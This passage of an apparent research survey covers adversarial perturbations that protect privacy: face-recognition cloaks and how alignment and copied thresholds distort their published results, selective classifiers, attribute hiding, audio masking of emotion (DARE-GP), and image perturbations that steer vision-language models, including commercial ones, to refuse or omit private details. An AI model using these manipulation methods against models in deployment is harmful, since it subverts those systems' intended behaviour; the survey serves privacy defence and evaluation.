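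The budget-allocating method instead loses protection because the size of the face changes. On IR152 it protected 95.3% of photos when the face was the size the perturbation had been computed for, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times that size, and 52.3% at 1.47 times. MI-FGSM had lost most of its protection before the size changed, because the sampling points had moved.

### Why broad changes on the face survive better

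The budget-allocating method differs from MI-FGSM in two ways that could explain its better results. It concentrates its changes on the face, and more of its pattern is low-frequency, meaning it varies smoothly over several pixels. To separate the two effects, Parlayıcı and colleagues used one program to make four kinds of perturbation with the same average budget. They either spread the budget evenly or weighted it towards the face, and computed the pattern either at full detail or on a 64-by-64 grid, which they then enlarged to fit the photo. The last column gives the loss in the whole-photo test after a half-pixel shift.

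| Budget | Pattern | Whole photo, % protected | Aligned, % protected | Loss from half-pixel shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Fine | 60.1 | 38.4 | 31.2 |
| On the face | Fine | 92.9 | 86.0 | 16.6 |
| Even | Broad | 41.3 | 31.5 | 0.4 |
| On the face | Broad | 91.8 | 87.6 | 0.2 |

Broad patterns depend little on where the image is sampled, because neighbouring pixels change by nearly the same amount. But a broad, evenly spread pattern gave the least protection of the four, even after alignment. Concentrating the perturbation budget on the face raised protection far more.

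That advantage comes partly from allowing stronger changes in the areas the recogniser uses. With the same average budget, the face-weighted patterns could change a pixel by up to 32, twice the limit for the even ones. The face-weighted patterns also moved many photos well past the threshold, so those photos could lose some protection and still not be matched.

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail first, gave similar results. In the whole-photo test, saving the files at quality 30 out of 100 cut MI-FGSM's protection from 55.9% to 28.7%, while the budget-allocating method's protection fell only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Unprotected photos still matched their originals after the same compression, so JPEG damage alone does not explain these protection rates.

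### Thresholds copied from one paper to the next

Ten of the thirteen methods judge a match by the same four thresholds, one for each of the common recognisers. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the values to code from July 2021 and found them repeated to six decimal places in the code of seven later methods. The 2021 code labels them as giving a false-accept rate of 1%, but none of the papers for these methods explains how the values were obtained.

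A threshold gives that rate only for pictures prepared in the same way as those used to set it. Whole photos of different people look more alike to a recogniser than aligned crops do, because they share framing and often background. A threshold that suits aligned faces is therefore too low for whole photos. Using the same 500 clean portraits as in their calibration for aligned faces, Parlayıcı and colleagues found these values:

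| Recogniser | Copied threshold | 1% threshold, aligned | 1% threshold, whole photo | False accepts at copied threshold, aligned | False accepts at copied threshold, whole photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

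FFHQ does not name the people in its photos, so some pairs in this calibration might show the same person. The researchers therefore repeated it on CelebA-HQ with one photo of each of 500 named people. The copied thresholds accepted 1.5% to 8.9% of pairs of different people as matches on whole photos and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned ones. The difference was smallest for FaceNet in both collections.

A threshold that is too low makes dodging look rarer than it should, because fewer photos score below it, and impersonation look more common, because more photos score above it. Papers often print both kinds of result side by side.

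For dodging, the copied thresholds made the loss from alignment look smaller than it was, because they understated the whole-photo results and so brought them closer to the aligned ones. MI-FGSM appeared to lose 19.3 points after alignment with the copied thresholds, compared with 30.5 points with correct thresholds.

The copied thresholds inflated the success rates for impersonation. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran AMT-GAN and DiffAM and scored the results on whole photos, correcting the thresholds lowered AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. Hu and colleagues' original table suggests the same problem. Even without protection, MobileFace matched 12.7% of the CelebA-HQ photos to the target and IRSE50 matched 7.3%, although the thresholds should have let through about 1%. This is weak evidence on its own, because there were only four target people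 and some of them may have resembled many others.

Alignment did not weaken these two makeup methods. With correct thresholds, it changed AMT-GAN's success by only 1.3 points, which could be chance, and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 points. A half-pixel shift lowered their success by no more than about two points. The problem with their published results is therefore the wrong thresholds, while alignment mainly weakens dodging.

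### Comparing two tests without a threshold

A difference between success rates can also mislead because success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. In another run with 300 photos, Parlayıcı and colleagues varied MI-FGSM's budget. Alignment lowered its success rate by 2.7 percentage points at a budget of 8, 22.2 at 16 and 5.2 at 32. At the smallest budget there was hardly any protection to lose, and at the largest most photos had more protection than they needed. Alignment changed the underlying similarity scores by about the same amount at all three budgets.

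They therefore proposed measuring that change directly. Take IRSE50, whose 1% thresholds are about 0.31 for whole photos and 0.27 for aligned ones. Suppose that a protected photo has a cosine similarity to its original of 0.25 in the whole-photo test and 0.36 after alignment. (These two cosines are made up for illustration.) The margin is the threshold minus the cosine, and dodging succeeds when it is positive:

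whole photo: 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06

aligned: 0.27 − 0.36 = −0.09

The photo escapes a match in the first test and fails to in the second, and its margin has changed by −0.15. Part of that change has nothing to do with the perturbation. An unprotected photo has a cosine of 1 with itself in both tests, so its margin goes from −0.69 to −0.73, a change of −0.04, simply because the threshold is lower. Subtracting this leaves −0.11. In general, with τ for the thresholds and c for the cosines,

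[(τ_aligned − c_aligned) − (τ_whole − c_whole)] − (τ_aligned − τ_whole) = c_whole − c_aligned

The thresholds cancel, so the result is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11 regardless of which thresholds are chosen. Parlayıcı and colleagues call this the paired cosine shift because it compares two scores for the same photo. A negative shift means that the whole-photo test overstates protection.

MI-FGSM's average shift was −0.109 on the four older recognisers and −0.239 on the three recent ones. The budget-allocating method's average shifts were −0.013 and −0.142, so its weakness was barely visible on the older recognisers. With the same budget and number of steps, TIP-IM's shift was +0.184 and MI-FGSM's was −0.046.

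The shift does not measure how many people a system would recognise, which depends on a threshold and a gallery. Interpreting it also requires assuming that a given difference in cosine means about the same in both tests. The spread of scores between different people supports this assumption, since it changed by no more than 10%, but MobileFace remained an exception. Its shift had the opposite sign to those of the other three older recognisers in five of six comparisons, and the researchers could explain only part of the difference.

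### Computing the perturbation through alignment

Including alignment when computing the perturbation can recover most of the lost protection. At each step, the program normally calculates the surrogate's embedding as f(resize(x + δ)), where x is the photo and δ the perturbation. Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced this with f(A(x + δ)), where A is the alignment and cropping step, as in LowKey. Different detectors place the facial points slightly differently, so the program also moves the points at random by a pixel or two at each step. About half of the steps still use the whole-photo resize so that the perturbation works in both tests.

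The table gives the percentage of photos protected by the original perturbations and by the repaired ones. The laboratory photos were aligned, and the commercial services prepared the photos themselves.

| Recogniser | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, repaired | Budget-allocating | Budget-allocating, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older recognisers, average | 24.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 98.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 38.6 | 25.8 | 81.6 |
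| MobileFaceNet | 5.9 | 62.2 | 73.1 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-100 | 0.7 | 42.0 | 20.5 | 78.4 |
| Face++ | 13.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 88.9 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 8.0 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 74.0 |

For the budget-allocating method, random rescaling without alignment gave about half of the improvement on the older recognisers. The rest required giving the program information about how the face would be aligned. In a separate run, adding one recent recogniser to the four older surrogates raised repaired MI-FGSM's protection against ResNet-100 from 60.3% to 86.0%.

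Using the whole-photo resize for half of the steps weakens the protection of aligned photos. Perturbations computed only through alignment protected 12 to 15 points more aligned photos from two recent recognisers, but far fewer whole photos. Parlayıcı and colleagues know of no working system that uses whole photos, so a user has little reason to include the resize, which mainly helps a method do well in both kinds of published test.

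The two commercial services tested about 100 photos each. In the laboratory's whole-photo test, the original MI-FGSM perturbations had protected 72% of these photos, and those from the budget-allocating method had protected all of them. Protection was much lower on the services, though some of the difference may come from their unfamiliar recognisers rather than alignment.

The Amazon figures use Amazon's documented match threshold of 80 out of 100. None of 300 pairs of different people scored above 10, so an operator could lower the threshold a long way before seeing many false matches. At a threshold of 10, the repaired budget-allocating method protected only 21% of photos and repaired MI-FGSM only 9%. Zero false matches in 300 pairs is still consistent with a false-match rate of about 1%, which is too high for searching a large gallery but acceptable for checking a few photos of one suspected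 person.

People are also rarely identified by comparing a photo with its own original, so Parlayıcı and colleagues compared protected photos with other photos of the same person. They used 142 people from CelebA-HQ with one to nine other photos each, and counted protection as successful only if none of them matched. Alignment still reduced MI-FGSM's protection by 27.5 points, from 92.1% to about 65%, while the repaired version lost only 1.2 points from 98.4%. Protection was higher in this test than against the original photo, partly because the researchers raised the threshold for larger galleries to keep false accepts at 1%. They did not search for the user among many other people, as a company like Clearview would.

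The repair did not make the perturbations less visible. Photos perturbed with MI-FGSM had an SSIM of 0.64 before the repair and 0.63 after it, and those perturbed with the budget-allocating method stayed at 0.89. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not test the repaired photos against an operator who purifies them or retrains a recogniser on them.

### How far the re-measurement reaches

Parlayıcı and colleagues also developed the budget-allocating method, in separate work that used the whole-photo test and the copied thresholds. They disclose this, and their correction lowers the kind of result they had published themselves. Still, their method gets the best figures in the study, and they chose the comparison. The main evidence that the usual test is misleading comes from MI-FGSM, a general technique from 2017 that they did not help design.

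The 2026 re-measurement found an average success rate of 31.6% for DiffAM with the copied thresholds, while Sun and colleagues had published 75.79%. DiffAM's own scoring code gave 30.8% on the same photos, so the gap must have arisen when the photos were generated. That step used the released program and its settings, with changes to make the program run on current software.

One difference was that Sun and colleagues averaged over five reference makeups, while the released program uses one by default. Parlayıcı and colleagues tried the five makeups named in the program's instructions, with one target person, and the average success rate rose only from 33.8% to 40.0%. The choice of makeup also mattered more than Sun and colleagues found. They reported success rates between 76% and 79% for five makeups, whereas the averages in the reproduction ranged from 34% to 53% with a partly different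 set. The cause of the remaining gap is unknown. A user who downloads DiffAM should not expect the published level of success, although the gap does not prove that the published figure is wrong.

Of the thirteen methods in the survey, Parlayıcı and colleagues ran only AMT-GAN, DiffAM and TIP-IM. They did not re-score CLIP2Protect, DiffPrivate or Protego. Their TIP-IM run used different target faces and surrogates from the original, so the direction of change in its score is more informative than the score itself. Alignment hurt MI-FGSM, helped TIP-IM and hardly affected AMT-GAN, so correcting the published figures for the other ten methods requires running each one again rather than subtracting a fixed amount.

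## Images that one approved classifier can read and others cannot

The tools described so far are designed to make every recogniser fail, but some people need one approved system to work. A job applicant, for example, may need a photo that an identity service's model can check automatically and all other models misread. *Only My Model On My Data* (Chai, Testa and colleagues, 2024) described a way to make such photos without access to the other models. Brian Testa later called the method E-MUSEUM. He also worked on DARE-GP, which has a similarly selective aim for speech, hiding the emotion while leaving the words clear enough to transcribe.

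### Friend and enemy classifiers

In 2018, Hyun Kwon and colleagues divided classifiers into friends, which should still read an image, and enemies, which should not. A 2019 version for faces alters the photo repeatedly to reduce a total of three losses, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020):

L_total = L_friend + L_enemy + L_distortion

The first loss is small when the friend classifier labels the altered photo correctly, and the second is small when the enemy classifier labels it incorrectly. The third measures how far the altered photo is from the original.

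The program can calculate the enemy's loss only with full access to the enemy's network, which users rarely have. Chai and colleagues add that the friend and enemy also had to have the same network design. *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (2020) did address unseen classifiers. Its method hides what kind of place a photo shows, such as a hospital or a place of worship, but it tries to mislead every classifier and doesn't keep the image readable for an approved one.

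### Feature map distortion

Chai and colleagues computed the perturbation without an unapproved classifier, using the approved network as the surrogate. Each layer of a convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of grids, called feature maps, that record where certain patterns occur. Different networks tend to extract similar features in their earlier layers, so a perturbation that scrambles those features in the approved network may scramble them in others too.

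The program looks for the altered image x* that maximises

J(x*) = MSE(f_feat(x), f_feat(x*)) − λ · CE(f_logits(x*), y)

The first term is the mean squared difference between the feature maps of the original x and x* at one chosen layer of the approved network. The second is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the approved network assigns a lower probability to the correct label y. Subtracting this loss keeps the network's prediction correct. The weight λ was 1 for objects and identities, and the researchers set it by experiment for expressions.

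The program starts from random noise within the budget, since the first term has a gradient of zero at the original picture, and then repeats one step 100 times:

x*_(t+1) = clip(x*_t + α · sign(∇J(x*_t)))

Here α is four brightness levels, and the clipping keeps each pixel within the budget and the 0 to 255 scale.

An image can satisfy both terms because many changes in a network's earlier layers have little effect on its later ones. The search finds a large change that barely affects the approved network's later layers. Other networks' later layers are insensitive to different changes, so the same change usually alters their output. In the researchers' example, the approved network's last convolutional layer responded almost identically to the original and altered pictures, while an unauthorised network's responses differed widely.

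The method's effectiveness depends heavily on which layer is distorted. With VGG16, a 2014 design, as the approved network, distorting the first of its 13 convolutional layers left a smaller relative, VGG11, with 52.8% accuracy. Distorting the eighth cut this to 8%. Distorting the last left it at 44% and also reduced VGG16's own accuracy to 64%. Chai and colleagues chose the best layer for each approved network by checking how the unauthorised networks performed, which a real user could not do. A user could probably still choose well by testing on a few public networks, because the same middle layers worked best against almost all of the five unauthorised networks tested with VGG16.

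### Results for objects, identities and expressions

The researchers tested six convolutional networks, using each in turn as the approved classifier. They kept only the pictures that all six had classified correctly, so every network started at 100% accuracy. The perturbation budget was 16. The table gives each network's accuracy on the altered pictures, in per cent.

| Task | Labels | Pictures | Approved network | Unauthorised, average | Unauthorised, range |
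|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 11.97 | 5.0 to 26.0 |
| Identities (CelebA-HQ) | 307 | 634 | 99.92 | 6.63 | 1.1 to 22.2 |
| Expressions (AffectNet) | 8 | 1,346 | 99.67 | 55.5 | 26.3 to 78.0 |

The identity result is weaker evidence about face recognition than it looks. These networks chose among 307 names from their training, whereas a working system compares embeddings with a gallery. They had also trained on about 14 photos per person, and all six agreed on the right name for only about half of the test photos. A recogniser trained on millions of faces might be harder to mislead.

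Only a third of the test photos showed expressions that all six networks classified correctly. These were presumably the clearest smiles and frowns, so the 55.5% average may overstate how well an unauthorised network would read an ordinary protected face.

### Why expressions are harder to hide

Chai and colleagues attributed the weak result for expressions to the small number of labels. To test this, they retrained the identity networks to tell apart only 10 or 50 people, and protection did get worse with fewer people.

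Part of the reason is luck. Feature map distortion does not push an unauthorised network towards any particular wrong answer, and a network that guesses evenly among eight expressions is right 12.5% of the time. Suppose a network still reads a share s of the altered photos and guesses evenly among k labels for the rest. Its accuracy is then

s + (1 − s)/k

The last column solves this for s. All figures except the number of labels are percentages.

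| Task | Labels | Unauthorised accuracy | Chance | Share still read (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 8 | 55.5 | 12.5 | 49 |
| Identities | 10 | 31.5 | 10 | 24 |
| Identities | 50 | 9.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Identities | 307 | 6.6 | 0.3 | 6 |

Lucky guesses therefore explain only a small part of the difference. On this rough model, the unauthorised networks could still recognise about half of the expressions but only a quarter of the faces from a set of ten people, although the number of labels was nearly the same. The ten-person figure is uncertain because every percentage behind it is a multiple of 1/26, which suggests a test on only 26 photos. But the gap is wide enough that something about expressions themselves probably matters. The expression networks were trained on 287,651 photos, tens of thousands per label, which may have made their features more robust. A smile also changes the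 shape of the whole mouth, which a perturbation of 16 brightness levels does not hide.

### Models built for another task

An operator may want information that the approved model was not built to find. Chai and colleagues therefore tested three object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, on the ImageNet pictures altered with an object classifier as the approved model. They measured average precision, a score that falls when boxes are missing, misplaced or wrongly named. They treated each detector's output on the original pictures as correct, so the score started at 100%, and it fell to about 4% on the altered pictures.

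The perturbations had much less effect on a free program that estimates ethnicity from a face. Its estimate stayed the same for 63.5% of the altered expression photos and 74.4% of the altered identity photos, though the second figure seems to come from just 26 photos. A photo altered for use by an identity service could therefore prevent most unauthorised networks from identifying the person correctly while still letting other software estimate the person's ethnicity.

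### How visible the changes are

The strong results need changes that people can see. With VGG16 as the approved network, the researchers varied the perturbation budget on the identity photos and measured structural similarity (SSIM).

| Budget | SSIM | VGG11 accuracy (%) | Average of the five unauthorised networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.973 | 86.56 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.909 | 25.31 | 17 |
| 16 | 0.754 | 2.37 | 5 |

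A score of 0.754 is well below the 0.88 for OPOM's masks and the 0.95 for Chameleon's. At a budget of 4, the picture looks almost unchanged, but VGG11 still identified most people correctly. A budget of 8 looks like the best compromise for identities. The researchers did not publish the same comparison for expressions, where protection was weak even at a budget of 16.

### What the tests left out

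Chai and colleagues did not test their perturbations against JPEG compression, resizing, purification, commercial services or an operator who retrains on protected photos. All six networks were convolutional, so the results may not hold for vision transformers, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another. The researchers did not compare their perturbations with random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the careful calculation.

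Compression is a bigger risk here than for Fawkes or LowKey, because the approved model has to read the compressed file too. If compression damages the perturbation, unauthorised models could become able to read the photo again, and the approved model could fail. The approved model could also fail when the company updates its software, because the new version is a different network and the perturbation was calculated to preserve only the old one's accuracy. The company would have to keep the old model running or ask for new photos.

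The approved model also has to stay private. The object test used networks that anyone can download. If an approved service relied on one of them, an operator could run the same network and read every protected picture.

### Hiding age, sex, race and expression

Tools that hide a person's identity do little to stop software from estimating their age, sex and race. In *Invisible-Face*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight recent tools of this kind and found that they hid facial attributes less than 3% of the time.

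Their own tool, Invisible-Face, has no approved model. It is designed to mislead every attribute classifier while keeping the photo natural enough to share with friends. It first searches for a small rectangle of the face from which classifiers can still identify all the attributes. A generator network then creates a perturbation inside that rectangle, within a budget of 8, guided by the gradients of several attribute classifiers. During training, another network tries to remove the perturbation, so the generator learns patterns that are harder to erase. The process takes about 1.5 seconds per photo on a graphics card.

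Yang and colleagues counted a photo as protected only if the classifier got every chosen attribute wrong. When they tested the perturbations on networks other than the surrogate, success fell by 17.2% on average, while the success of other perturbation methods fell by at least half. They also tested the face services of Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Face++ on sex, age and expression. Invisible-Face did better than the other methods that add perturbations to hide identity or attributes, but Yang and colleagues described its success as only moderate. A program that redraws the face hid more, but it made the person look different.

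The perturbations survived some attempts to remove them. Denoising networks trained on pairs of protected and unprotected photos lowered the perturbations' success rate by about 10%. Inpainting, in which software regenerates parts of the picture, was more effective and cut the rate to 69.7%.

When an attribute has only two values, a protection that nearly always fools the classifier can give the attribute away. If a classifier got the sex wrong in every protected photo, an operator who knew the photos were protected could reverse its answers. The photo reveals least when the classifier is right half the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it less serious for age and race, which have more than two categories. They also say their tool makes classifiers less confident. Neither point helps much when an attribute has two values and the classifier is nearly always wrong.

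### Multimodal models that answer questions about photos

An operator no longer needs a separate classifier for each attribute, because a multimodal model, also called a vision-language model, accepts a photo and a question in ordinary words. One part of the model turns the photo into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these along with the words of the question. The operator can ask about anything, and even a request to describe the picture may produce the person's age and race.

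Photos can reveal private information through details other than faces. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 522 everyday photos, 299 of them without people, and wrote questions about what each photo suggested about its owner's income, job, health, home or marital status. Three open models answered 77% to 94% of these questions when the photos were unprotected. The researchers counted answers without checking whether they were right, but a confident wrong guess about someone's health can also do harm.

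Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, took the simplest approach and tried to make the model refuse every question about a photo. Their program, ImageProtector, looks for a perturbation δ, within a budget of 8, that minimises

−(average over models and questions of log p(R | x + δ, q))

Here p is the probability that a model responds to question q with R, a stock refusal such as an apology for not being able to help. The user cannot know what an operator will ask, so the program uses questions written by another language model instead.

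The researchers tested six models whose weights are public and computed a perturbation for each. On average, the models refused to answer 95% of the time when the perturbation had been prepared with the same question the operator later asked, and 86% of the time when it had been prepared with 50 general questions. They also refused 84% of general-knowledge questions unrelated to the photo. Preparing one photo against general questions took about 46 minutes on a graphics card.

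A little random noise removed almost all the protection, cutting refusals from above 90% to nearly zero, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on clean photos from 92% to about 80%. One step of purification with a diffusion model cut refusals to below 20%, with accuracy at 82%. Shao and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy makes noise an insufficient countermeasure, but an operator searching thousands of photos for home addresses would probably accept the lower accuracy.

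A related threat is that someone could fine-tune a multimodal model on a person's private photos, with captions that identify that person. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes a defence that alters the whole photo collection before any such training, much as Fawkes does for face recognition.

### Approving some questions and blocking others

A photo that makes a model refuse every request is also useless for harmless purposes, such as sorting holiday pictures or describing them to a blind person. Newer methods therefore apply the distinction between friendly and enemy classifiers to questions. They are meant to make the same model describe the building in the background but refuse to guess the age of a woman in the photo.

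Fan and colleagues put both aims into one loss. With q_p for private questions and q_u for ordinary ones, and each term averaged over the practice questions, the program minimises

−0.6 · log p(refusal | x*, q_p) + 0.4 · log p(refusal | x*, q_u)

The first term rewards refusing private questions, and the second penalises refusing ordinary ones. With a budget of 6, the percentages of questions answered changed as follows.

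| Model | Private, before | Private, after | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 77.5 | 23.6 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6 | 13.6 | 97.0 | 94.7 |
| Otter | 93.1 | 24.8 | 93.4 | 88.6 |

Without the second term, BLIP-2 answered only 74.8% of ordinary questions, and the extra refusals added almost no privacy. Private questions that the program had not been trained on were harder to block. InstructBLIP answered 32% of them and Otter answered 36%. Occupation was among the hardest attributes to hide, probably because uniforms and tools make it obvious.

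Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, reached a similar balance with a method called ProAda. Most of its steps adjust the perturbation so that the model answers "unknown" to a private question, and every ninth iteration adds a step that preserves the model's answer to an ordinary question. ProAda also shifts the numerical form of each private question to make it harder to block, while a small classifier checks that the shifted version still counts as private. This prepares the perturbation for questions worded in new ways.

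One test used BLIP-2 and 200 photos containing things like passports, faces and signs of illness, with a perturbation budget of 16. Given the protected photos, the model answered "unknown" to 93.0% of private questions and kept nearly the same answer to 92.4% of ordinary ones, although the program protecting the photos had been tuned on only a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the ordinary ones. In one example, the model identified a skin condition from the original photo but not from the protected copy. An older method that ignored the type of question blocked 91.3% of private questions but preserved only 55.3% of ordinary answers.

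Bai and colleagues also tested their method on edited photos, a test missing for feature map distortion. Both privacy protection and ordinary use got worse, so routine editing can expose private details and spoil approved uses of the same photo. After rotation, the model blocked 62.0% of private questions and preserved 79.6% of ordinary answers. After blur, noise or changes in brightness, both figures were about 80%.

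Another way to give one party access is to let it undo the perturbation. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) presents CloakDiff, which lowered multimodal models' average performance at inferring sex, income, education, occupation and marital status by 45%. The program can later restore a close copy of the original. As with Chameleon's masks, the protection then depends on keeping the means of restoration from the operator.

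### From open models to commercial ones

Most of these methods need access to the model the operator will use, or to one very like it. Fan and colleagues found that perturbations almost never transferred between models, except weakly between BLIP-2 and its close relative InstructBLIP. ProAda's perturbations, computed on BLIP-2, changed 53.8% of InstructBLIP's answers to private questions but only 10.4% of LLaVA-1.5's. Adding momentum, which helps perturbations transfer between image classifiers, reduced the InstructBLIP figure to 38.9%. Zhang and colleagues list three other methods aimed at multimodal models, and two of them, ReasonBreak and GeoShield, are meant for models the user cannot inspect.

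In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer by targeting the model's internal activity instead of its exact words. They recorded this activity for pairs of answers, such as "a person on a bench" and a version that adds age and race. The average difference in activity within the pairs gives a direction that corresponds to leaving such details out. They found a second direction, nearly at right angles to the first, for refusing direct questions. The program then looks for a perturbation that pushes the model's activity in one or both directions.

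A perturbation for the first direction, tested on the three open models used to compute it, removed 60% to 86% of the words that revealed age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. It also harmed ordinary use more than Fan and colleagues' loss did. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 62.3% to 47.6%, and the other two models lost about a fifth to a quarter of theirs.

Xing and colleagues then tested three commercial models on the altered photos and, for comparison, on photos with random noise of the same strength. The table gives the percentage reduction in revealing words.

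| Commercial model | Random noise | PrivMark, computed on LLaVA-1.5 | PrivMark, computed on Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 35.0 |

Even in the best case, about two thirds of the revealing words remained, and all three companies had released newer models by the time the paper appeared. Random noise accounted for much of the reduction on GPT-4o and Claude. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL, noise alone removed 44.9% of the words, and perturbations computed on LLaVA-1.5 removed 56.6%. The noise was not negligible, since it also reduced a face detector's success by 28.3%. Xing and colleagues warn against presenting PrivMark to users as a privacy guarantee, and they leave open how well it would work against an operator who designs a countermeasure.

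## DARE-GP: one evolved sound that hides emotion in speech

A smart speaker sends what it hears to its maker's servers, where software turns the words into a command. The maker could also run the recording through an emotion classifier without telling the user. *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion* (Testa, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presents DARE-GP (Defeating Acoustic Recognition of Emotion via Genetic Programming), a system meant to prevent this while keeping commands recognisable. It plays the same prepared sound whenever somebody gives the speaker a command. In digital tests against most classifiers, the sound hid the emotion and left the words intact in about two thirds of recordings. Against the one classifier built on a large pre-trained speech network, it did both in only about a third.

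Testa and colleagues worried that advertisers could target people in moods that lead to impulse buying. They pointed to patents from Amazon, Microsoft and Spotify, research at Apple, and Amazon's Halo service, which openly assessed emotion in users' voices. They presented no evidence that any company secretly classifies people's moods from their smart-speaker commands.

A user cannot change the smart speaker's software, send test recordings to a hidden classifier or find out which emotions it detects. The protection also has to start while the user is still talking. Testa and colleagues therefore needed a universal perturbation that a second loudspeaker could play. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) had shown that adding a single noise can make an audio model misclassify new recordings. Such noise also worked to some extent on other models, especially when the goal was to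 cause any error rather than a specific one.

DARE-GP leaves the words of a command recognisable so that the command still works, which means any emotion in the words is still exposed. To check how much the words reveal, Testa and colleagues gave 106 commands and test phrases to two programs that judge sentiment from text. Google's program found strong sentiment in only eight, including "say the word burn", and the other program rated "Alexa, shut up" as positive. Short commands evidently reveal little about mood, but people may reveal more when they speak to an assistant in whole sentences.

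### Three tones

The masking sound consists of three steady tones, each described by four numbers. Testa and colleagues set these limits:

| Property of each tone | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 to 4,000 Hz |
| Amplitude in the digital file | 0.0067 to 0.04 |
| Start | 0 to 0.5 seconds after the sound begins |
| Length | 2.5 to 4 seconds |

If each tone is a plain sine wave, the sound at time t is

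m(t) = a_1 · sin(2π f_1 t) + a_2 · sin(2π f_2 t) + a_3 · sin(2π f_3 t)

where each tone counts only between its own start and end. Twelve numbers therefore define the whole perturbation, whereas a perturbation for a small colour photo has tens of thousands. The frequency limits keep the tones within the range of speech, partly because ultrasound can harm people's health. The limit on amplitude protects the transcription and keeps the sound from annoying people. Testa and colleagues found that varying the start and length worked better than a single monotonous tone.

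To see how tones can change a classifier's answer, the researchers masked different frequency bands of a recording and measured the effect. In one angry utterance, the bands that counted most towards "angry" were the second and fourth formants and everything above 4,000 Hz. (Formants are resonances of the throat and mouth, numbered from the lowest.) When three tones were mixed in, the bands they affected counted against "angry", and the classifier answered "happy". This is a single example. The search does not allow tones above 4,000 Hz, so the tones could not directly cover the highest of those bands.

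A quiet tone can have a large effect on MFCCs, which combine the logarithms of the energy E_k in K frequency bands:

c_n = Σ_k log(E_k) · cos(πn(k − ½)/K)

If a band contains 1 unit of energy from the voice and a tone adds 9, the logarithm of the band's energy rises by 2.3. If the voice supplies 100 units, the same tone raises the logarithm by less than 0.1. A soft tone therefore changes the logarithm most where the voice is weak. Each coefficient c_n depends on all the bands, so a change in one band can alter nearly all the coefficients.

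Classifiers that use spectrograms start from the energy at each frequency, so the tones change information that very different networks use. Perturbations often transfer badly because they fit the quirks of one network, and a perturbation with only twelve numbers has little room to do that. These are good reasons to expect transfer, but they don't guarantee it, because a network can learn to ignore steady tones.

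Tones prepared with one set of speakers failed when Testa and colleagues tried them on people from another set. The search also produced different tones for a group of three men and two women than for a group of five women. The tones seem to mask the way particular people express emotion, so a visitor to the house may get little protection.

### The genetic search

Genetic programming searches for a good solution by imitating natural selection. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier use against speech-to-text software, in which the search altered one recording at a time until the software produced a chosen transcript. DARE-GP instead searches for one sound that hides emotion in many recordings.

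The search begins with a population of candidate sounds, each represented by twelve numbers. The program mixes every candidate with a sample of recordings and gives the results to a surrogate emotion classifier and to Vosk, a free speech-to-text program. The surrogate is a seven-layer network that uses MFCCs to choose among eight emotions with 87.7% accuracy. The search uses only the surrogate's output scores and needs no gradient. This helps because a transcript is either right or wrong, so it provides no gradient to follow.

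The program then chooses parents for the next generation by tournament. It draws three candidates, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. Mediocre candidates sometimes win, which keeps some variety in the population, though the two worst never can.

In crossover, which happens with a probability of 0.5, two parents exchange some of their numbers to produce two new sounds. One new sound might get the low tone from the first parent and the high tone from the second. Mutation, which happens with a probability of 0.1, rescales all of a sound's numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and shuffles them. A value of 0.25 that stood for a frequency of 1,075 Hz may then stand for a length of about 2.9 seconds. Such large changes often make a sound worse, but they help the search find different sounds when all the candidates have become alike.

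Testa and colleagues ran 40 generations on RAVDESS, a public collection in which 24 actors speak two sentences in eight emotions. This took about 20 hours and produced what they call "factory default" sounds. Another ten generations adapted these sounds to the people who needed protection, represented by two actresses from a second collection, TESS. The program then chose the sound that performed best on recordings set aside for this choice. In a home, only the adaptation would need the household's speech.

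### How the search scores a sound

The score, or fitness, is the product of two parts:

fitness(m) = deception(m) × transcription(m)

Write p(x) for the surrogate's score for the true emotion in recording x, and p(x + m) for its score once the program has mixed in the sound m. For a sample S of recordings,

deception(m) = average over S of max(0, p(x) − p(x + m)) + 50 × (number of recordings in S misread)

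The transcription part is zero if any transcript in the sample changes, or if Vosk's confidence in any transcript falls below a set minimum. Otherwise it is 1 minus the average loss of confidence.

Take a sample of two recordings. In the first, the sound lowers the true emotion's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and another emotion comes out on top. In the second, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the surrogate still gets the emotion right. The average fall is 0.4, and the one misreading earns a bonus of 50:

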